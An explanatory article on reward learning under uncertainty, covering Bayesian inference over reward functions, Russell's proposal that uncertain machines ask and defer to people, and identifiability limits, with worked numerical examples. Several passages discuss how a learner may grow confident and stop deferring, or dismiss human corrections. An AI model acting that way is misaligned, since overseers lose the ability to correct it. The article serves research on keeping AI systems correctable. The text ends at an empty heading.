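# Reward Uncertainty in Familiar and Novel Situations

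## Learning what people want from evidence

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a machine uses what people do and say to infer what they want. In the older and still more common approach, an engineer writes down an objective for the machine to pursue. In reward learning, the machine has to estimate the objective, and reward uncertainty is a measure of how far off that estimate could be. Some researchers hope to use this uncertainty, because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to check with them before it acts. Whether it still has that reason after learning a great deal depends largely on how well its evidence applies to situations it has not yet encountered.

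### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose a robot is laying the table in a family home. The state is the current arrangement of table, crockery and people. Picking up a fork and putting it down are actions. Each action leads to a new state, but not always the intended one, because the fork may slip. A reward function assigns each state, or each action in a state, a number for how good it is. A table the family would be glad to sit down at gets a high number, and a fork on the floor gets a low one. These elements, together with a limit on the number of steps, make up a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or sets the odds of each action, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

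A reward function for a real household would need an enormous number of entries, so researchers usually simplify. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a course of action by a list of features and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. For setting the table, the features might be forks in place, minutes taken and plates broken. Learning what the family wants then means learning the weights.

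The family could not write the weights down, but it can supply evidence, usually in one of three forms. In a demonstration, someone lays the table while the robot watches. In a comparison, someone looks at two laid tables and picks the better one. In a rating, someone gives a single table a score, say seven out of ten. Many other things carry information too. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines an alien who looks round empty houses and works out that people do not want their vases to fall, because the vases are in the middle of the tables. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he counts inaction, commands, permissions and even social structures as evidence.

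### Bayes' rule over reward functions

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function it considers possible. It also needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function affects what they do or say. When the person acts, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that someone with that reward function would have acted this way, then rescales the results to add up to one. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. In one of Russell's examples, a robot observes that Harriet, an airline passenger, accepts her assigned window seat without looking at the seat map. Someone who cared a lot about aisle seats would probably have looked, so the robot gives more probability to reward functions on which Harriet is indifferent or prefers the window.

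The usual choice model is called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people tend to pick the better option but sometimes slip, and that the chance of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward. A parameter, often written β, sets how reliable the person is. When β is zero the person picks at random, and when it is very high they almost never err. If one option beats another by 2.2 points, people choose the better one about nine times in ten when β is 1 and about 81 times in 82 when β is 2. The parameter also controls how fast the agent learns. In one approximation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, raising β has the same effect as adding demonstrations to the evidence.

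Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that watches a person put a fork to the left of a plate. At first the robot cannot tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot of the table. In an example with invented numbers, the two rules start at even odds, and people follow their own rule nine times in ten and otherwise happen to do what the other rule prescribes. The original demonstration leaves the odds unchanged because both rules predict it equally well. If someone then moves the plate and again puts the fork to its left, the probability that forks belong to the left of plates rises to 90 per cent. A second demonstration of this sort raises it to about 98.8 per cent, and a third to about 99.9. With more such demonstrations, the probability can get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent but never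 reach it.

### Why an uncertain machine would ask

Russell bases a general proposal on this kind of learning, with three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as it can. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell intends the principles to guide researchers, not to serve as laws for a machine to follow. By preferences he means everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future.

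Russell expects the safety to come from the uncertainty. A machine that is unsure of its objective can treat a person's shout to stop as evidence that it is about to do something people do not want, whereas the shout adds nothing to the calculation of a machine that takes its objective as known. In Russell's example, a robot called Robbie can book Harriet an expensive hotel. Robbie's estimate of the booking's value to Harriet is spread evenly between −40 and +60, so booking straight away has an expected value of +10, while doing nothing has a value of 0. Robbie can also announce the plan and let Harriet veto it. She has a 40 per cent chance of disliking the hotel and stopping the booking, which gives a value of 0, and a 60 per cent chance of letting it go ahead, which gives an average value of +30. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30, or +18.

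The extra 8 points come entirely from Harriet's knowledge of things Robbie doesn't know. The gain is smaller if Harriet often misjudges her own interests or finds questions tiresome, and Russell allows for both. The more often she errs, or the more a question bothers her, the more uncertain Robbie has to be before asking is worthwhile.

### The difficulty and a possible answer

Learning reduces the advantage of asking first. Suppose Robbie has booked many hotels for Harriet and has narrowed its estimate of this one's value to between +29 and +31. Booking at once and asking first now both yield about +30, so if a question would annoy Harriet even briefly, Robbie does better not to ask. Bayes' rule allows the range to narrow this far, because enough evidence can make the agent arbitrarily confident. So a machine that asks and defers because it is uncertain seems bound to lose its reason for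 doing so if it learns successfully.

Russell himself asks whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring, and answers that it will. If the prior gives some probability to Harriet's true preferences, Robbie will grow confident in the truth, and Harriet will never have a reason to switch it off. If the prior excludes them, which is a case of misspecification, Robbie can become certain of something false. For example, if Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents and Robbie's prior allows only values from 25 to 75 cents, Robbie ends up sure that she values them at 25. Russell's remedy is to give some probability to every logically possible preference, but he shows how easily a prior can leave one out. A prior over a single price for paperclips, for instance, excludes the possibility that Harriet values them at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 at weekends.

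Neither half of that reply keeps the agent asking, but an answer based on where the agent is confident might. Here, a situation is familiar if its reward has influenced some human choice or judgement that the agent has observed, and novel if its reward has influenced little or none of the evidence so far. The answer rests on two claims. First, evidence raises the agent's confidence about the reward of familiar situations but leaves it roughly where the prior put it for novel ones. Second, novel situations keep arriving for as long as the agent operates. If both claims hold, the agent can be nearly certain about most of what it does on a given day and still have something to ask.

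In the table-setting example, every diner so far has been right-handed. The rules "left of the plate" and "left of the plate, except for left-handers, who get the fork on the right" therefore predict all the demonstrations equally well, and even a thousand such demonstrations would not change the odds between them. If the odds began even, the robot is sure where to put the family's forks but evenly split about a left-handed guest's. Its behaviour depends heavily on those starting odds. A robot whose prior favoured the simple rule by a thousand to one will put the guest's fork on the left without asking, although it has learned nothing about left-handers.

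Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come closest to stating this answer in print. They treat the reward function an engineer writes as one more piece of evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the setting she had in mind. In their example, an engineer named Alice designs a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on lava-free ground. The robot therefore can't tell from the reward function whether Alice is indifferent to lava or wants it avoided, and should remain unsure about this while trusting what she wrote about grass.

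They also call it inevitable that agents will meet new scenarios, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important use of the remaining uncertainty. But they assert the inevitability in one sentence and do not argue that new scenarios will keep arising. They worry about a mistaken reward function, not about a machine that has learned enough to stop deferring. They add that the method cannot work well unless the prior gives weight to something reasonably close to the true reward.

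Other researchers have built local confidence into their methods more often than they have argued for it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers had only clear weather in mind, and combines reward functions that designers wrote separately for different environments. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions in passing that a distribution over rewards makes an agent aware of its uncertainty in states it has not seen.

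In his later essays *If We Succeed* and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running. This presupposes that the machines still have something to learn. New situations would be an obvious source of new information, but Russell does not make that connection in either essay, or in his exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the proposal, in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In that exchange, he describes a weak prior that gradually converges while the machine acts cautiously and asks permission, and Yudkowsky disputes that such deference would last.

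### Doubt that evidence can remove, and noise that it cannot

A machine may have no reason to ask a question even when it cannot predict the answer. Even a robot that is 99.9 per cent sure of the plate rule cannot be certain where the next fork will go, because people follow their own rule only nine times in ten. The remaining tenth is noise, which more demonstrations would not reduce. A few answers would, however, nearly settle the robot's doubt about left-handed guests. Statisticians use "epistemic uncertainty" for doubt that evidence can remove and "aleatoric uncertainty" for noise. An agent that considered only how unpredictable the answers are would keep asking the family about its forks and might never ask about left-handed guests.

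The choice model determines how much of a surprising choice the agent attributes to error rather than preference. In Russell's example, a chess player loses through a blunder, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose. Boltzmann rationality avoids this by allowing for errors, but it treats them as random. Errors in a consistent direction do not average out, so more evidence makes the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes simple assumptions about the designer's errors, such as that they are independent, and they leave systematic bias to future work.

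Uncertainty about the reward can also be permanent, when no obtainable evidence bears on it. As Russell points out in his essay, the machine can then average over the reward functions it considers possible and pursue the average as if it were a known objective. This shortcut is invalid when more evidence might come in, because the average leaves out what the machine would gain by learning more. So high uncertainty is not enough to make a machine ask. Someone's answer must also be able to reduce the uncertainty, and be worth more than the trouble of getting it.

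### What deployed systems hold

The agents discussed so far assign a probability to each reward function they consider possible. Most deployed systems have no such explicit distribution. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell said that two popular types of reinforcement-learning agent have no representation of their objective. The training process supplies a reward signal and the agent adapts to it. Developers of chat assistants commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate or rank an output, and then train the assistant to score well on it. A standard reward model returns one number for each output, with no indication of how far off it could be.

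People disagree about whether this could change. Astral Codex Ten argued that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train modern networks, has no natural place for uncertainty about the objective. Russell replied that the point applies only to systems that rely on deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with more programmable methods. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that deep learning itself could achieve what Russell wants, but only after more research. Some research systems do use explicit distributions over reward functions. Bayesian T-REX, an algorithm from Niekum's group, takes demonstrations of a task, such as setting a table or playing an Atari game, ranked from worse to better. It then estimates how likely each of many reward functions is to explain the ranking.

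## What the evidence settles and what it leaves open

If an agent has an explicit distribution over reward functions, its confidence about the reward in each state can be calculated to check whether it becomes confident only where the evidence is informative. The calculation assumes that the true reward function is among those the agent considers possible and that people rate and choose as the agent's choice model describes. Under these assumptions, the pattern does appear. But it also depends on the prior, and the states about which the evidence is informative are not simply those people have visited.

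### Road, grass and water

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross ground made up of road, grass and water. Each terrain has an unknown value, and the reward for a stretch of ground is the average of these values, weighted by each terrain's share of the stretch. The robot's prior for each value is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The priors are independent, so information about one terrain does not change the estimates for the others. People rate stretches of ground, and each rating equals the stretch's true reward plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

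Precision is one divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Each terrain starts with a precision of 1, and each rating of pure road adds 1 to the precision for road. After 100 ratings, the precision for road is 101, so its standard deviation is 0.10. After 25 ratings of grass, the standard deviation for grass is 0.20. Nobody has rated water, so its standard deviation is still 1.

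The reward for a stretch that is half road and half water has a standard deviation of 0.50, down from 0.71 before any ratings. The drop comes entirely from the road half, and ten thousand more ratings of road would still leave the standard deviation at 0.50.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the designer expects people to like any flat surface, and so gives the robot a prior in which the worths of road and water are correlated at 0.9. The same 100 ratings of road then reduce the standard deviation for water to 0.44, with no ratings of water. The first rating of road alone reduces it to 0.77.

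| State | Ratings | Standard deviation, independent prior | Standard deviation, road and water correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Grass | 25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Water | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Half road, half water | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The robot's best guess about water also changes. If the ratings of road average 2, the robot now expects water to be worth 1.78 and puts the chance that water is worth less than zero at about 1 in 30,000. The robot is right to be this confident if the correlation is a fair summary of what people want. But if the correlation was only the designer's hunch, the robot can never discover the mistake from ratings of road, because they contain no information about whether the values of road and water are correlated.

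### How one rating affects the estimate of another state

One formula covers all of these cases. List the features of each rated stretch as φ₁, φ₂ and so on, so that pure road is (1, 0, 0), and let x be the features of any other stretch. The variance of the agent's estimate at x is then

V(x) = xᵀ [P₀⁻¹ + (φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ)/σ²]⁻¹ x

where P₀ is the covariance matrix of the prior and σ² is the variance of the rating error. Taken one rating at a time, the formula means that a rating of φ lowers the variance at x by C²/(V(φ) + σ²), where C is the covariance between the rewards of the two stretches just before the rating. If C is zero, the rating changes nothing at x.

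The formula uses the features of the rated stretches but not the ratings themselves, so the agent can work out in advance how sure a rating will make it. For the same reason, surprising ratings do not make the agent less sure. If the 100 ratings of road had swung between −10 and 10, the standard deviation for road would still be 0.10, because the agent takes the size of the rating error as known.

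The robot's uncertainty depends on the combination of features in each rating, not just on whether a feature was present. Suppose all 100 ratings are of stretches that are half road and half water, and the prior is independent. The robot can then estimate the worth of that mixture to within 0.10, but its standard deviations for pure road and pure water are each still 0.71. The difference in worth between road and water keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41, so the robot still cannot tell whether water is better or worse than road, even though every rating involved water.

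### A laptop and a table

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) applies a more general form of the same update to a robot arm that learns from people's corrections. In its example, the arm is carrying coffee to its user, who pushes it away from her laptop. A table stands near the laptop, so the push also moves the arm away from the table. A robot that keeps only its best estimate of her preferences will then avoid both, even though she might not mind it passing over the table. A robot that also tracks its uncertainty is confident that it should avoid the laptop but unsure about the table.

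Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose the robot starts with independent priors of standard deviation 1 on a weight for the laptop and a weight for the table. Each push changes the arm's exposure to the table by a fifth as much as its exposure to the laptop, so it is a noisy measurement of the laptop weight plus a fifth of the table weight. After 20 pushes, the standard deviation is 0.29 for the laptop and 0.98 for the table. The robot's best guess for the table weight is a fifth of its guess for the laptop weight, so it leans towards avoiding the table, but this means very little with a standard deviation of 0.98. If each push had changed both exposures equally, the standard deviations would both have been about 0.72, and the robot could not have told which object she minded.

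C is zero when the laptop is so far from the arm's path that small pushes do not change the arm's exposure to it. Losey and O'Malley find that the robot cannot learn about the laptop from this arrangement.

Their update is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, and it allows the person's preferences to drift a little between corrections. Over years of operation, this drift limits how confident the robot can become about familiar matters and reduces its confidence about neglected ones. If each weight gains a variance of 0.01 per round and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of a weight that the robot measures every round levels off at about 0.31, while that of a weight it never measures rises from 1 to 1.41 over a hundred rounds.

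Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only on a simulated arm with simulated users. It learned faster than a standard method that keeps only a best estimate, even though the users gave biased corrections, which break the filter's assumption about errors. They measured the error in the estimated weights and the reward lost as a result. Neither measure shows whether the robot's stated uncertainty matched the actual size of its errors. A robot would need that match to know when to ask.

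### Comparisons

Reward models for chat assistants usually learn from comparisons between responses. A choice between two options depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the difference between their features takes the place of φ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound for this case. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Boltzmann rule. Write θ* for the true weights, θ̂ for the estimated ones, and Σ for the average of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the n pairs that people compared. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

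√[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)] ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²]

where d is the number of features, B limits the size of the weights, C is a constant and λ is any positive number. The factor γ shrinks as the possible rewards spread further apart, because a person who nearly always picks the same option reveals little about how much better it is. The left-hand side weights each error by how well the comparisons covered its direction. In a direction that no comparison covered only the λ term remains, and the bound allows almost any error there.

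In the terrain example, suppose people compare road with grass 100 times and are close to indifferent, which makes each comparison as informative as possible. A standard approximation then gives the difference between road and grass a standard deviation of 0.20, down from 1.41. The worth of road alone still has a standard deviation of 0.71, because adding the same amount to both terrains would not change any choice between them. That uncertainty does not matter when a robot is choosing between road and grass. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example in which two options share a feature. The comparisons give no information about that feature, but the choice between the options does not depend on it.

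The uncertainty about water's reward stays at 1 as long as nobody compares water with anything. If people also compare grass with water 100 times, the uncertainty about the difference between road and water falls to 0.28, although nobody has compared those two directly. For options whose rewards have nothing in common, Zhu and colleagues state that comparisons can determine all the differences in reward when they link every option to every other, directly or through a chain. An option that nobody has compared with the rest stays as uncertain as the prior made it.

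Poor coverage also matters for an agent that ignores its uncertainty and acts on its best estimate. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in one four-option problem, a policy that picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. On the same problem, a policy that marks down poorly covered options improves steadily with more data.

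### What people avoid

Demonstrations can inform an agent about states that people don't visit as well as those they do, because someone who goes out of their way to avoid a place reveals something about it.

Suppose a tile on a path is worth either −10 or 0, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. The demonstrator can cross the tile or take a detour that has a reward of −2. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of the Boltzmann rule in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward a person can expect after taking it. If β is 1, someone who thinks the tile is worth −10 takes the detour 99.97 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks it is worth 0 takes the detour only by mistake, 11.9 per cent of the time. A single detour therefore multiplies the robot's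 odds on −10 by about 8.4, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.89. Three detours raise it to 0.998, even though the robot has never seen the demonstrator cross the tile.

With β at 0.3, one detour raises the probability only to 0.72 and three raise it to 0.95.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how much reward the demonstrator gave up to avoid the tile. Suppose the tile is far from the demonstrator's route, and crossing it would require a detour with a 10-point travel penalty. People will then avoid the tile whether it is worth −10 or 0, so their behavior leaves the odds between those values nearly even. The robot's belief about the tile's reward therefore stays at the prior, except for what it can infer from other states whose rewards the prior correlates with the tile's.

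Detours are much better at showing that a tile is bad than at showing how bad it is. Suppose the tile might also be worth −20. A person would take a detour worth −2 almost every time, whether the tile was worth −10 or −20. Starting from even odds, the robot would need to see nearly 7,000 such detours in a row before −20 became ten times as likely as −10. One detour worth −12 would do almost as much, because it separates −20 from −10 exactly as well as a detour worth −2 separates −10 from 0. As Bajgar and colleagues point out, an agent can know which of two actions is better and still be very unsure of the rewards. That is enough for a robot with a short way round, but a robot whose only way round is worth −15 would need to know whether the tile is worth −10 or −20.

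The figure of 7,000 detours also depends on the choice model being right about very rare mistakes. The model predicts that people will step on a −10 tile by mistake about once in 3,000 trips and on a −20 tile about once in 66 million, but real people get distracted at rates unrelated to these predictions.

Visiting a state does not guarantee that anyone can learn its reward, either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a starting state that an agent leaves at once and never returns to. Adding any amount to that state's reward would not change the agent's decisions, because the agent receives that amount whatever it does. For example, if every demonstration begins on a front step that the demonstrator leaves at once and never returns to, a robot sees the step in every demonstration but cannot learn the reward for standing on it.

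Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, ran an experiment similar to the terrain example. A person steered a simulated ground vehicle through part of a village that had asphalt and grass but no mud, and kept almost entirely to the asphalt. The learner considered 64 reward functions, with each terrain's weight at −2, −1, 0 or 1. Ellis and colleagues measured its uncertainty about each weight on a scale where 0 means certainty and 1 means all values are equally likely. With a nearly uniform prior, the final uncertainty was close to 0 for asphalt, 0.974 for grass and 0.981 for mud.

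The driver's avoidance of grass left the learner almost as unsure about grass as about a terrain that was not there. This seems to result from the method rather than from avoidance itself. Ellis and colleagues set β at 0.3, which treats the driver as unreliable, and designed the method to associate rarely visited terrain with uncertainty. The method gave grass a weight of −0.258, a little higher than −0.5, the average of the four possible values. A learner that accounted for what the driver gave up by staying off the grass might have inferred more about it.

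Uncertainty about mud depended more on the prior than on the driver's demonstrations. Ellis and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same demonstrations, which included no mud, but used a prior that encoded a preference among the terrains. Uncertainty about mud fell to 0.797. They also trained a model that keeps only a single best estimate. Its weight for mud stayed at the starting value of 0, above the −0.304 it learned for grass, so it ranked mud above grass without evidence for that ranking.

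### Limits that more data cannot remove

Some uncertainty remains no matter how much evidence of the same kind an agent collects. Suppose the robot receives an unlimited number of ratings, all of stretches that are half road and half water, and they show that the mixture is worth exactly 1. The values of road and water must then add up to 2, but they could be 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, and more ratings of the mixture cannot show which pair is correct. The reward function is only partially identifiable, and statisticians call the set of all pairs that add up to 2 the identified set.

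A Bayesian agent's beliefs about where in this set the truth lies come from its prior. Even with the same unlimited evidence, the standard deviation for road settles at 0.71 with an independent prior, 0.22 with a prior correlation of 0.9 between road and water, and 0.97 with a correlation of −0.9.

Econometricians have studied this for decades. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, observes that a Bayesian with a proper prior can always analyse a model of this kind, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", since for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. With the independent prior, the difference between road and water is one of these quantities. When the data identify a quantity, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, and agents with different priors come to agree. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, which cites Poirier, notes that this influence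 does not disappear under partial identification.

A posterior does not show which part of its confidence came from evidence. As Florens and Simoni (2021) explain, Bayesian analysis does not require the extra restrictions that would identify the answer, so the robot gets an ordinary-looking standard deviation of 0.22 whether it learned that figure or its designer supplied it. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) find that, in large samples, Bayesian sets of most probable values leave out parts of the identified set, while frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges.

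An agent that considered only its 95 per cent most probable reward functions could dismiss some that the evidence doesn't count against. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting an estimate of the identified set, meaning the values consistent with the data, and information about the prior within it, alongside the usual Bayesian result. The same practice would show a person overseeing a robot whether the robot's certainty about water comes from what people said or from how someone set it up.

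Researchers often deal with partial identifiability by making an assumption that removes the ambiguity, for instance that road and water are worth the same. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) examines priors for people who find such an assumption plausible but not certain. These priors give some probability to the assumption holding exactly and the rest to its failing. This is more honest than simply assuming it, but ratings of the mixture can never show whether road and water are worth the same, so the probability the robot gives to the assumption will always depend on its starting value.

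### Rewards that agree in one environment and disagree in another

Demonstrations can leave doubt about which reward the demonstrator is pursuing, because different rewards can make the same policy best. Researchers first came across this ambiguity while studying reward shaping, in which engineers add small extra rewards to speed up an agent's learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They assigned every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Whatever the agent gains on entering a state of high potential, it loses on leaving, so the extra rewards cancel along any route. Ng and colleagues proved that these extra rewards never change the best policy, and that, apart from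 rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve it without further assumptions about the environment.

So for an agent that learns rewards from behaviour, every choice of potential gives another reward function that fits the demonstrations. Cao and colleagues count how many numbers in the reward function remain undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function has n × k entries. The demonstrator's policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In a house with 100 states and 4 actions, an agent that knew the exact probability of a person taking each action in each state would still have 100 numbers to guess.

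Behaviour does not show whether someone does a thing for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose a hall has two buttons. The left one opens a door to the garden and the right one opens a door to the study, and in every demonstration a woman presses the left one. She may want to be in the garden, or she may like pressing the left button. A reward function that gives 2 points for reaching the garden and one that gives 2 points for pressing the left button give every route the same total, so no number of demonstrations changes the odds between them.

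Then an electrician swaps the wires. If she wants to be in the garden, the robot should now press the right button, but if she likes the left button, it should press the left. The two reward functions favored the same actions before the rewiring, but now favor different ones in the robot's only decision. Shaping rewards that depend on moving between places would still cancel after the rewiring. A reward for pressing the button does not cancel, because pressing it now has a different result.

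*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of evidence leave uncertain about the reward, given an unlimited amount of each. The reward in this paper can depend on the whole transition, meaning the state, the action and the resulting state.

| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
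| Demonstrations by someone who never errs | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states she visits, so rewards elsewhere are almost free |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, how an action's reward divides among its possible results, and transitions nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and transitions nobody can reach |
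| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only transitions that cannot happen |

The first row gives exactly what we can infer from avoidance. In the states that a perfect demonstrator never visits, the reward can be almost anything, as long as going there would not have been better than what she did.

Comparisons of fragments leave the least uncertainty about the reward, partly because people make mistakes. If someone always picked the better fragment, their choices would reveal only the order of the fragments, but when people err more often on fragments that are close in value, their error rates also reveal how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on people's errors following the Boltzmann rule exactly, and on having enough data to measure how often each error occurs.

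Much of this doubt does no harm in a fixed environment, because most of the reward functions that fit the evidence lead to the same behaviour. The robot in the old hall could safely press the left button without knowing why the woman did. Skalse and colleagues show that the doubt can do harm when an agent learns in one environment and acts in another, even if the two differ only slightly. Suppose a robot picks up forks successfully nine times in ten and drops them otherwise. Its evidence may show only that the average reward for reaching for a fork is 0.9. That could mean 1 point for a success and 0 for a drop, or 2 points for a success and −9 for a drop. On a wet day, when the robot drops half the forks, the average is 0.5 under the first reward function and −3.5 under the second, so it should carry on if the first is correct and stop at once if the second is.

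Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any average reward, some reward function fits the old evidence perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The proof assumes that reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. A learner that assumes reward doesn't depend on the outcome has fewer reward functions to consider, but it can then go wrong as the robot in the rewired hall might.

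*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis from finite lists of states to continuous ones, such as the positions of a robot arm, but the limit remains. It finds that, for a given starting distribution and given transition probabilities, demonstrations identify the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in states that the demonstrator's policy has no chance of reaching.

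Observing someone in a second environment reduces uncertainty about the reward much more than collecting more data from the first. In the rewired hall, a single choice by the woman raises the probability from 50 to 88 per cent, with β at 1. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent can recover a reward function up to a constant if it knows the exact policies of two people who share that function but act in sufficiently different environments or discount the future at different rates. Their result applies to demonstrators who, like Boltzmann-rational ones, have some chance of taking every action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies learning from several experts instead of one.

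In practice an agent has to estimate the policies from limited data. Cao and colleagues note that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in those estimates can cause large errors in the reward. The states in question also have to be reachable in the two environments. If both houses have a cellar that nobody could enter, comparing them can't show what the cellar is worth.

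## When a learner is confident about situations it has not seen

The robot in the terrain example could tell water from grass and calculate its posterior exactly. A robot that lacks either ability can report a small standard deviation for a situation it has no evidence about.

### Water that looks like grass

Suppose the delivery robot's designer never thought of water. The robot describes each stretch of ground by how much of it is road and how much is grass, and its camera registers water as grass. People have again given 100 ratings of road and 25 of grass. The robot's standard deviation for water is now 0.20, the same as for grass, although it should be 1 because nobody has rated water. If the ratings of grass average 1, the robot calculates about a 1 in 2 million chance that water is worth less than zero, whereas a robot with a separate feature for water would calculate a 1 in 2 chance.

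Ratings of water make the problem worse. Suppose water is really worth −5 and people rate it 25 times. The robot counts these as ratings of grass, so its estimate for both terrains drops from 0.96 to −1.96, which is far too low for grass and far too high for water. The estimate's standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.14 no matter how badly the new ratings fit the old ones.

A model of a person can leave things out in the same way. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans's 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses learners that infer rewards from behaviour but are wrong about what a person could do, what she knew or how far ahead she was planning. In one example, a person dislikes studying but does it every night to do well on a test. A learner that considers only the evenings might conclude that she likes studying. It would predict her evenings correctly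 until the test, but afterwards it would still recommend studying.

### Checking whether any reward function fits

A robot can check for this kind of error by testing whether any reward function it considers would explain what people do. The robot without a water feature predicts a rating of about 0.96 for water, with a standard deviation of 1.02. A rating of −5 is nearly six standard deviations below that, so its model is probably wrong.

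Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built such a check into a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, passing a laptop on the way. The arm's reward functions weigh the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. Most methods fix β, the parameter for how reliable the person is, but this arm estimates it together with the weights. When some set of weights explains a demonstration well, the posterior concentrates on those weights and a high β. When none does, it concentrates on a low β, as if the person had been moving almost at random. At β = 0 every set of weights predicts the demonstration equally well, so the posterior over the weights is the same as the prior.

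Twelve people guided the arm by hand. Ten of the twelve demonstrations of keeping the cup away from the laptop gave a high β and the right weights. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the arm had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

The check failed when the participants started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to stay clear of the laptop. The arm inferred from one such path, with high confidence, that people wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other participants' paths went close to the laptop, so pooling all twelve demonstrations lowered the confidence again. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots consider more reward functions, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong one that fits. They propose collecting much more input, since eventually no single wrong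 reward function will explain all of it.

A low β can also occur when no feature is missing. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The arm measured closeness by adding up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration would have lowered the cup to table height at once. The arm therefore treated single demonstrations as noisy even though it had the right feature, but it found the right weights from all twelve together.

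For pushes during a task, the arm uses a quicker estimate:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the arm's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of a push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u\* and β̂ is high. Someone trying to level the cup may lower it by accident, but their push is a very inefficient way to lower it, so β̂ is low. In a user study with another twelve people, using this estimate significantly reduced the arm's errors when participants corrected something it had no feature for, and made no significant difference when it had the feature.

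Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot doing a task together with a person could respond to a low β by stopping to ask. For a robot working on its own near a person, they say it may be appropriate to dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it keeps the robot from learning something false about the table, but it also means ignoring people when they object to something the designer left out.

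The check also needs some human input. Until someone has rated water, demonstrated a path around it or pushed the robot away from it, the robot has no input about water that its reward functions could fit poorly. Its standard deviation is still 0.20 when it first approaches a pond.

### Adding features over time

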